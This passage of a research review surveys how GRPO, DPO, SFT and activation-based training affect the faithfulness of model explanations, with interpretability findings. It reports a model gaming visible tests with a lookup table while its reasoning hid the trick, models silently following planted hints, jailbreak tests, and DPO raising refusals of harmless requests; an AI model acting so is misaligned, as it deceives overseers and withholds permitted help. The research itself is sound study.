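The old reward may have made that shortcut less attractive, because a model given a false opening line could silently ignore it and still earn full credit. The new reward required the model to correct the line in its reasoning. If the model rarely did that, nearly all its samples on such questions would have earned the same low reward, leaving GRPO with little to learn from. On questions with correct text, the model could easily have been both right and consistent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the starting model must already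 be able to tell good information from bad.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward a model for depending on its reasoning. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak about 13% of the time. They used GRPO with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The bonus $d$ is 1 if the model decides differently after its complete reasoning than it does when the reasoning is cut short.

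The bonus reward made no measurable difference. The model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 before RL, 0.520 after RL for accuracy alone, and 0.549 after RL with the bonus. These differences were smaller than those between runs with different random seeds. The bonus also did not increase the dependence it was meant to strengthen.

Mendi and Bent trace the problem to the bonus. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short also pushes it towards speaking, so a correct decision to stay silent can earn the bonus regardless of what the reasoning said. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. The bonus mostly measured whether reasoning was present, rather than whether its content mattered.

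That explains why a higher bonus would not have meant more faithful reasoning, but not why the bonus failed to increase the dependence it measured. One possible reason is a weak training signal. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight samples received the same reward, so those groups gave no training signal for GRPO. More varied sampling, larger groups and longer training cut the share of such groups to about 3 in 16, but the model's decisions were no better than before.

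Even a small bonus may have a large effect on training. Suppose all eight decisions in a group are correct and four earn the bonus. The rewards are 1.3 and 1, with a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Standard GRPO gives the samples with the bonus an advantage of +1 and those without it an advantage of −1, the same as if four decisions had been right and four wrong. Reducing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.03 would leave these advantages unchanged.

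The explanations did get better at naming the right kind of reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error. They named it correctly 37.8% of the time before RL, 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% with the bonus. But an explanation can correctly describe the conversation without describing why the model spoke. A better bonus would compare the complete reasoning with filler of the same length, or with reasoning from another conversation, so that the model could earn it only through relevant content.

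### GRPO against DPO

The algorithm might matter as well as the reward. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* compares the two on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At the largest size, GRPO had an accuracy of 0.755 when the model gave its single most likely response, and a self-consistency score of 0.885. Its faithfulness score from natural language inference, which judges whether one text follows from another, was 56.4% higher than DPO's, and its score from a language-model judge was 29.9% higher. In the smaller models, DPO's gains were steadier than GRPO's.

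The percentages are relative, so their importance depends on DPO's starting score. A rise from 0.20 to 0.31 would be about 56%, and so would a rise from 0.50 to 0.78. Inference and judging also rely on what the text says, so a model could score well with reasoning that supports its answer but did not help produce it.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) kept an answer-only reward but changed which parts of a response could influence the update. In their "CoT Gradient" method, the model processes the whole response as usual, but only chain-of-thought positions contribute directly to the parameter update. Two other methods limit how the model can learn to answer directly from the prompt, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update. All four keep ordinary GRPO's rules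 for sampling, scoring and computing advantages, so they define negative examples in the same way.

In one task, Jia and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could get 75% of the reward by copying it. Ordinary GRPO taught Gemma3-1B to follow wrong guesses more and more often, though the model seldom mentioned the guess in its reasoning. All four altered updates made it mention the guess much more. Jia and colleagues also changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning to see which affected the answer more. The answer increasingly followed the prompt after ordinary GRPO, but after CoT Gradient it depended at least about as much on the reasoning as on the prompt.

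In another task, Gemma3-4B repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests that it could see. With every method, it learned to pass nearly all of these tests, often by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. It passed only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary GRPO, the reasoning almost never revealed the trick and described generic bug fixes instead. Three of the four altered updates often made the trick visible in the reasoning, CoT Gradient most reliably, but none of the four stopped the cheating.

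The effect also carried over to hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary maths problems and then tested it with wrong hints. The models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary GRPO were similarly accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the GRPO model followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint less and less as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly in about 90% of the responses that followed one.

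A model can show a shortcut in its reasoning without admitting that it is one. In Jia and colleagues' example of a repaired program, the model trained with CoT Gradient writes in its reasoning that the code doesn't handle certain inputs, offers "a corrected version" and writes out the lookup table. It never describes this as cheating. The model may simply have learned to draft its answer in the chain of thought, since the update trains that text directly. A monitor could still catch the shortcut, but only if it read the code and ignored the model's description.

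## What do these methods change inside the model?

Most of the evidence so far comes from what trained models write. But two models can write the same explanation for different reasons, so a better explanation doesn't show that training has connected it to how the model decides. Researchers have also looked inside models before and after training, but mostly to study toxicity, accuracy and how models follow cues, rather than explanations.

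A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and thousands of neurons then process the information at each token separately. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Researchers mainly use these tools:

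- *Probes* are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as whether it is toxic, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.
- *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. If the output changes, those activations matter.
- *Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction or vector, to the activations and tracks how the output changes.
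- *Weight comparison* subtracts the parameters before training from those after it.

### Does SFT only add a thin layer?

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) summarises an early finding by Jain and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks. The training produced "wrappers", which are small, task-specific changes in the later layers, and left most of the models' earlier capabilities in place.

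Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found something similar for cues. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong answer, then replaced the outputs of some attention heads with their outputs when the cue was absent. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

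These heads seem to exist before any post-training. Most of the base models already followed cues in plain text, but they rarely answered correctly in chat format. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed cues at least as often as a model that had been through SFT on 939,000 examples. They also got this effect without training, by subtracting the base model's activations at one layer from the SFT model's and adding the difference to the base model. The base model then chose the cued answer on 87% of 120 questions, compared with 78% for the SFT model.

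SFT can activate a mechanism that none of its examples demonstrate. If a model already has some internal record of why it chose an answer, SFT on explanations might teach it to use that record. It might instead activate an unrelated habit, and a developer could not tell from the training text which had happened.

SFT on long reasoning seems to change more than a thin layer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models on maths with SFT and with RL, starting from the same base model and using the same dataset. They compared the results using a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature $k$ has a vector $w_k$ for rebuilding the activations of each model, and the score

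$$\frac{\lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert w_k^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert w_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally and 1 for a feature that only the tuned model has. Most features scored close to 0.5. But after SFT a substantial number scored above 0.8, and some scored close to 0, meaning that the tuned model had largely dropped them. The new features appeared early in training and mostly stayed.

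Crosscoders can exaggerate such differences. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that they separate a base model's features from a chat model's only after a correction for artefacts. Shi and colleagues' SFT models also learned to copy a teacher's reasoning, while their RL models learned from their own samples. Some of the new features may therefore reflect the teacher's writing style rather than SFT itself.

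### DPO and toxic text

The best-known internal study of DPO is by Lee and colleagues, who examined in 2024 how it makes a model less toxic. Their account depends on how neurons add information to the residual stream. The output of a layer's neurons is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron $i$ and $m_i$ is how active the neuron is on the current text. Some of these vectors promote swear words and slurs. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in the weights but changes earlier layers so that the toxic neurons become less active. The model bypasses its ability to write toxic text rather than losing it.

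Yang and colleagues confirmed that the vectors barely change, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO. But they found that the toxic neurons explain little of the improvement. They trained four models on 24,576 preference pairs and then gave each original model the average activations that selected neurons had after DPO. A classifier scored the models' continuations of 1,199 provocative prompts for toxicity, from 0 to 1:

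| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching four wider groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Steering away from toxicity | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 2% to 24% of DPO's effect. The four wider groups match or exceed DPO's effect in two models and achieve 85% and 94% of it in the other two. These groups include neurons that promote toxicity and became less active, as well as "anti-toxic" neurons that became more active.

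The success of patching the four groups is less surprising given that together they contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of all the neurons. The patch leaves out the rest, most of which DPO had moved slightly toward toxicity. Still, the results make it hard to believe that DPO works by turning off a few bad neurons.

If DPO affects inconsistent explanations the way it affects toxic text, the model would keep its tendency to write them, but many small changes would together make other explanations more likely. That would improve a consistency score without giving the model any new access to its reasons.

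### Is DPO just a steering vector?

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that DPO does little more than add one direction to a model's activations. It starts from the same result as Razin and colleagues: on a choice between two single tokens, DPO pushes the final hidden state $h$ in the direction $u^+ - u^-$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

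This is correct, but it isn't special to DPO. The corresponding direction for SFT is

$$\nabla_h \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) = u^+ - \sum_j p_j u_j,$$

which is the chosen token's unembedding minus the average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Nor does the formula imply that different preference pairs push in the same direction. A pair that contrasts "sails" with "seas" has a different $u^+ - u^-$ from one that contrasts "truthful" with "deceptive".

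The case for a shared direction therefore rests on measurements. Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on general preference data and measured how the final hidden state shifted on each prompt. Most of these shifts were nearly parallel to their average, with cosine similarities well above 0.9. Adding a preference direction to the original model improved its alignment scores and reduced toxicity, but larger amounts degraded the text. Subtracting the average direction from the DPO model nearly restored the original behaviour. They conclude that DPO changes a model's behaviour without changing its beliefs.

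But nearly parallel shifts don't require such a simple change to the weights. Suppose training adds a matrix $D$ to a layer's weights, so that an input $z$ gives an extra output $Dz$. If $D$ is the two-by-two identity matrix, it can produce shifts in any direction. The inputs $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ still give nearly parallel shifts, with a cosine similarity of $99/101$, or about 0.98, because each shift equals its input and the inputs are nearly parallel.

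A single vector can also reproduce much of the effect of other training methods. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, one direction reproduced the effect of SFT. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), a single trained vector recovered most of the improvement from RL when added at lower or middle layers, but less when added near the output. The vector's direction seems to matter. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), another study of RL, trained a new vector at right angles to the original at each of two layers, and neither new vector worked as well as the original.

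Adding a constant vector $v$ to the final hidden state could not teach a model to give the right reason in each case, because it changes the logit of token $j$ by the same amount, $\langle v, u_j \rangle$, for every prompt (ignoring a rescaling step that most models apply first). This could make "positive language" less common in explanations of hotel reviews, but it could not make the model cite positive language only when that language had influenced the verdict. A vector added at an earlier layer is less limited, because later layers can respond to it differently depending on the prompt.

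*MetaSteer* (2026) provides some evidence on which changes need to depend on context. It compared single steering directions with a preference-trained change whose effect varies with context, across 150 concepts and six models. Single directions captured broad changes, such as changes of language or output format, fairly well. They were worse at concepts such as the framing of an argument, which seems closer to what an explanation needs.

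The location of the preference signal in the model is also uncertain. Raina and colleagues place it mainly in the last few layers. *Alignment may be localized*, a post on LessWrong, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version and found that the signal was strongest in a few middle layers. Copying the tuned model's activations from those layers into the base model made its responses more like the ones people preferred, and a low-rank approximation, which keeps only a few directions, worked nearly as well.

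What the model learns from preference data may be the bigger worry. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) fitted preference data by steering interpretable features, which let them see which features the training used. It relied much more on features of style and formatting than on features related to honesty. Comparing two responses cancels out only the style they share, and in ordinary preference data the chosen response is often better formatted. Pairs that a developer has selected for consistency might not have this problem, but DPO removed redundant wording in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that such pairs can also teach style.

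However, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) found that the effect of steering a model's internal representation of valence, roughly how good or bad things are, on its choices grew markedly during the DPO stage of training. The researchers tested OLMo-2-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage. Every checkpoint read the same transcripts with and without steering, so the steering must have acted through the hidden state rather than the text. The researchers conclude that DPO made use of a representation that already existed.

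DPO training can therefore strengthen a link between an internal state and behaviour, which is the kind of change needed for faithful explanations. But the behaviour here was a choice rather than an explanation. The DPO stage also used different data from the SFT stage before it, so the result doesn't show that the contrast between responses strengthened the link.

### How much does RL change the weights?

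Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights before and after training for ten models and seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. These were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and runs with different data, random seeds or even algorithms changed many of the same ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a comparison with SFT, which changed about 85% to 95% of the weights, compared with 5% to 30% for RL.

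Rounding could account for some of this difference, since many of the "unchanged" weights may have moved slightly. Suppose a weight of 0.02 is stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The nearest values the format can represent are about 0.00012 away, so a change of less than about 0.00006 is lost when the weight is saved. A typical optimiser changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL, a change would show up only after about 60 steps in the same direction. At 0.00001, which is common in SFT, it would take about six steps.

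Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO among the RL algorithms, and DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so sparse changes don't seem to require fresh samples. The team also found that the changes to almost every matrix were nearly full rank, so they could move activations in almost any direction. This fits poorly with Raina and colleagues' description of DPO as an almost rank-one change, in which only one direction matters. Both could be right if the weights change in many directions but activations on typical prompts shift mostly in one, as in the two-by-two example.

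*The Path Not Taken* (2025) examined which directions change. A weight matrix stretches some directions of its input much more than others, and its singular values measure how much it stretches each one. RL left these values nearly unchanged and only slightly rotated the directions that the matrix stretches most. The same held for RL that trained models to use tools over several turns and for RL with human feedback. The paper concludes that RL and SFT change the weights in quite different ways, and that efficient training methods designed for SFT may therefore transfer poorly to RL.

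These weight measurements are weak evidence of whether a model's explanation is connected to its decision, because a small change in the right place could connect the two when a large one might not.

### Circuits and features after SFT and RL

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer science questions, before and after training it on such questions. The original circuit had 297 heads, about half of the model's heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads, including 52% of the original 297. After RL, it had about 296, including 68% of the original heads. They conclude that RL preserves circuits better than SFT does.

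With circuits this large, much of the overlap could be chance. A random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, so the SFT figure is only 6 points above chance, while the RL figure is about 17 above. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also produced their RL model by training the SFT model further, so RL must have restored some heads that SFT had removed, unless the search for circuits gives different results each time. Repeating the search on the original model would show how much of the difference is noise. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* argues for such checks in general, citing work in which standard interpretability tools "explain" even random networks.

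Shi and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because their SFT and RL models both started from the base model. RL added far fewer new features than SFT and kept changing which ones were most prominent until late in training. To find the features behind RL's better results outside maths, they took questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and selected features that were more active in the RL model across five tests. This left 50 features in one model and 16 in another. Turning these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and turning them up in the base models led those models to answer 13% to 56% correctly.

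However, the RL model had answered all of these questions correctly and the base model had failed all of them, so any change in score had to be a drop for the RL model and a gain for the base model. Changing the same number of random features would show how much the results depend on the particular features selected. Turning off the selected features in the RL models also lowered performance on two new tests, which is better evidence that they matter generally.

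Gupta and colleagues give the clearest example of RL changing how a model reaches an answer. They compared DPO checkpoints with the final RL checkpoints trained from them, and cues had a stronger effect after RL in 12 of 13 tests. In two models, they then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For cues that suggested an answer, this swap moved the cues' effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Swapping random sets of six other layers moved it by less than 30% once they excluded every layer containing a main cue-following head. In one of the two models, earlier random sets that included such a layer had moved it by 63% to 74%, so RL may act partly through that layer too.

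Because the cue mattered more after this RL stage, an explanation that had been accurate could have become less accurate even with the same wording. Gupta and colleagues measured only answers, so their results don't show whether the models' explanations changed to reflect the cue's greater influence.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues, Ni and colleagues, and Hase and Potts all judged unlikelihood training by what their models wrote or answered, which doesn't reveal what the penalty changes inside. The mathematics allows a limited prediction. For a discouraged token $c$ with probability $p_c$, the penalty moves the final hidden state along

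$$-\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\Big(u_c - \sum_j p_j u_j\Big),$$

which is away from the token's own unembedding and towards those of the likely alternatives. Nothing in this expression refers to how the model reached its answer. If the penalty connects explanations to decisions, it must do so through the choice of which explanations to penalise.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to make models resist harmful requests using negative preference optimisation, which resembles DPO but uses only the rejected responses. They could not get it to work well after much tuning and left it out of their main results.

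### Training the activations to match

Irpan and colleagues' main contribution is a method that trains the activations directly. Activation consistency training (ACT) takes a question with a cue and the same question without it, and trains the model to process both in the same way. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_\theta^{t,l}(\text{with cue}) - h_0^{t,l}(\text{without cue}) \big\rVert^2,$$

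where $h^{t,l}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h_0$ comes from the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every token made the model unstable. The method uses paired inputs but no responses at all, so it has no text to copy and none to penalise.

They first checked the idea with patching. When they copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B's run on the cued prompt, the model avoided following the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Patching a single layer gave 65%.

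They then compared ACT with two methods that train on responses. One was the consistency training of Chua and colleagues, in which SFT teaches the model to give its clean response to the cued prompt. The other was DPO, with the clean response as the chosen one and the model's response to the cued prompt as the rejected one. DPO therefore had the same positive examples as SFT, plus negative ones. The share of test questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion was:

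| | Before training | SFT | DPO | ACT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 86.7% |

Adding negative examples helped the smallest model and made the result worse for the other four. The rejected responses may often have been no worse than the preferred ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted most suggestions, so its responses with and without the cue would usually have reached the same answer, and DPO would have contrasted two good responses. Razin and colleagues found the same problem with pairs of refusals.

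The jailbreak experiments fit this explanation. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, so the rejected response was always worse. On one test of disguised requests, DPO blocked clearly more attacks than SFT in three of the five models and about as many in the other two. DPO also made all five models refuse more harmless requests in one of two tests. ACT blocked far fewer attacks than either method but caused few extra refusals.

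SFT and ACT achieved similar results on sycophancy but changed the model's activations differently. In Gemma 3 4B, ACT brought the activations on the two prompts closer together, as intended, while SFT moved them further apart. ACT also barely reduced the SFT loss. A model can therefore learn to give matching responses to two prompts while processing them less similarly than before, so matching responses are only weak evidence that the model processes the prompts in the same way.

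*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended this to methods that match attention patterns or neuron activations. These methods and ACT changed the residual stream in similar directions, while SFT on clean responses changed it in a different one. For all four methods, blocking the change in the middle layers removed almost the entire effect. Copying one middle-layer activation from a model trained with one of the internal methods into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original had followed a wrong suggestion.

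Matching activations did not always help. When users kept rejecting a model's answers, its replies became increasingly distressed. SFT nearly eliminated this problem, but all three internal methods made it worse. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the internal methods matching activations over the prompt, while the problem develops in the model's responses. Explanations are also part of the response, so ACT might be a poor way to train them. ACT also aims, like other consistency training, to remove a cue's influence rather than to make the model report it.

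### Are the explanations tied to the answer?

None of these studies shows that contrastive training ties explanations to the computation behind the answer. The toxicity and steering results better fit the simpler account that DPO mostly changes which text the model produces. But they don't rule out such a connection, because nobody in these studies trained a model on explanations and then checked where they came from. The valence study suggests that DPO can connect an existing internal state to a choice, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that SFT can do something similar for explanations without any rejected examples.

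Existing consistency scores can't show what these methods change inside the model. A higher attribution score, for example, means that the answer and the explanation depend on more of the same words. This could happen because the explanation draws on the computation that produced the answer, or because the model reads the prompt again and picks out the same words independently.

A better test would keep the text the same and change only what caused the answer. Suppose a prompt contains two hints that both favour option C, a professor's opinion and a classmate's note. While the model processes the prompt and chooses its answer, the researcher blocks attention to one hint so that only the other can influence the answer. The researcher keeps only questions where the model picks C with either hint alone but not with both blocked. After the model answers, the researcher removes the block and has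 the model explain its choice.

The prompt and the answer read exactly the same whichever hint the researcher blocked. Only the activations left over from choosing the answer differ. The measurement is

$$T = P(\text{cites professor} \mid \text{only professor active}) - P(\text{cites professor} \mid \text{only classmate active}).$$

A model that builds its explanation from the text alone would score zero, because the text doesn't show which hint mattered. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08 before training. If they rise to 0.75 and 0.20, then $T$ rises from 0.02 to 0.55, and the explanations now depend on what caused the answer. If they rise to 0.75 and 0.73, the model has only learned to cite professors. In both cases, admissions of following the professor become far more common, so a test that measured only admissions would count both as large improvements.

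To find out what contrast adds, a researcher would measure $T$ for the original model, one trained with SFT on good explanations, and one trained with DPO on the same explanations paired with worse ones. Repeating the measurement with an irrelevant sentence blocked instead would check that the model isn't just reacting to the disruption. Training could also change the decisions rather than the explanations, so it would be worth measuring how much each hint affects the answer before and after training.

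Blocking attention to a cue is practical. Gupta and colleagues reduced it to zero in every layer of Gemma-2-2b, and the model followed the cue no more often than if it had been absent. Finding enough questions where either hint alone is sufficient may be harder. The test also applies only to post-hoc explanations. For a chain of thought, the more direct test is to edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly, as Jia and colleagues did.
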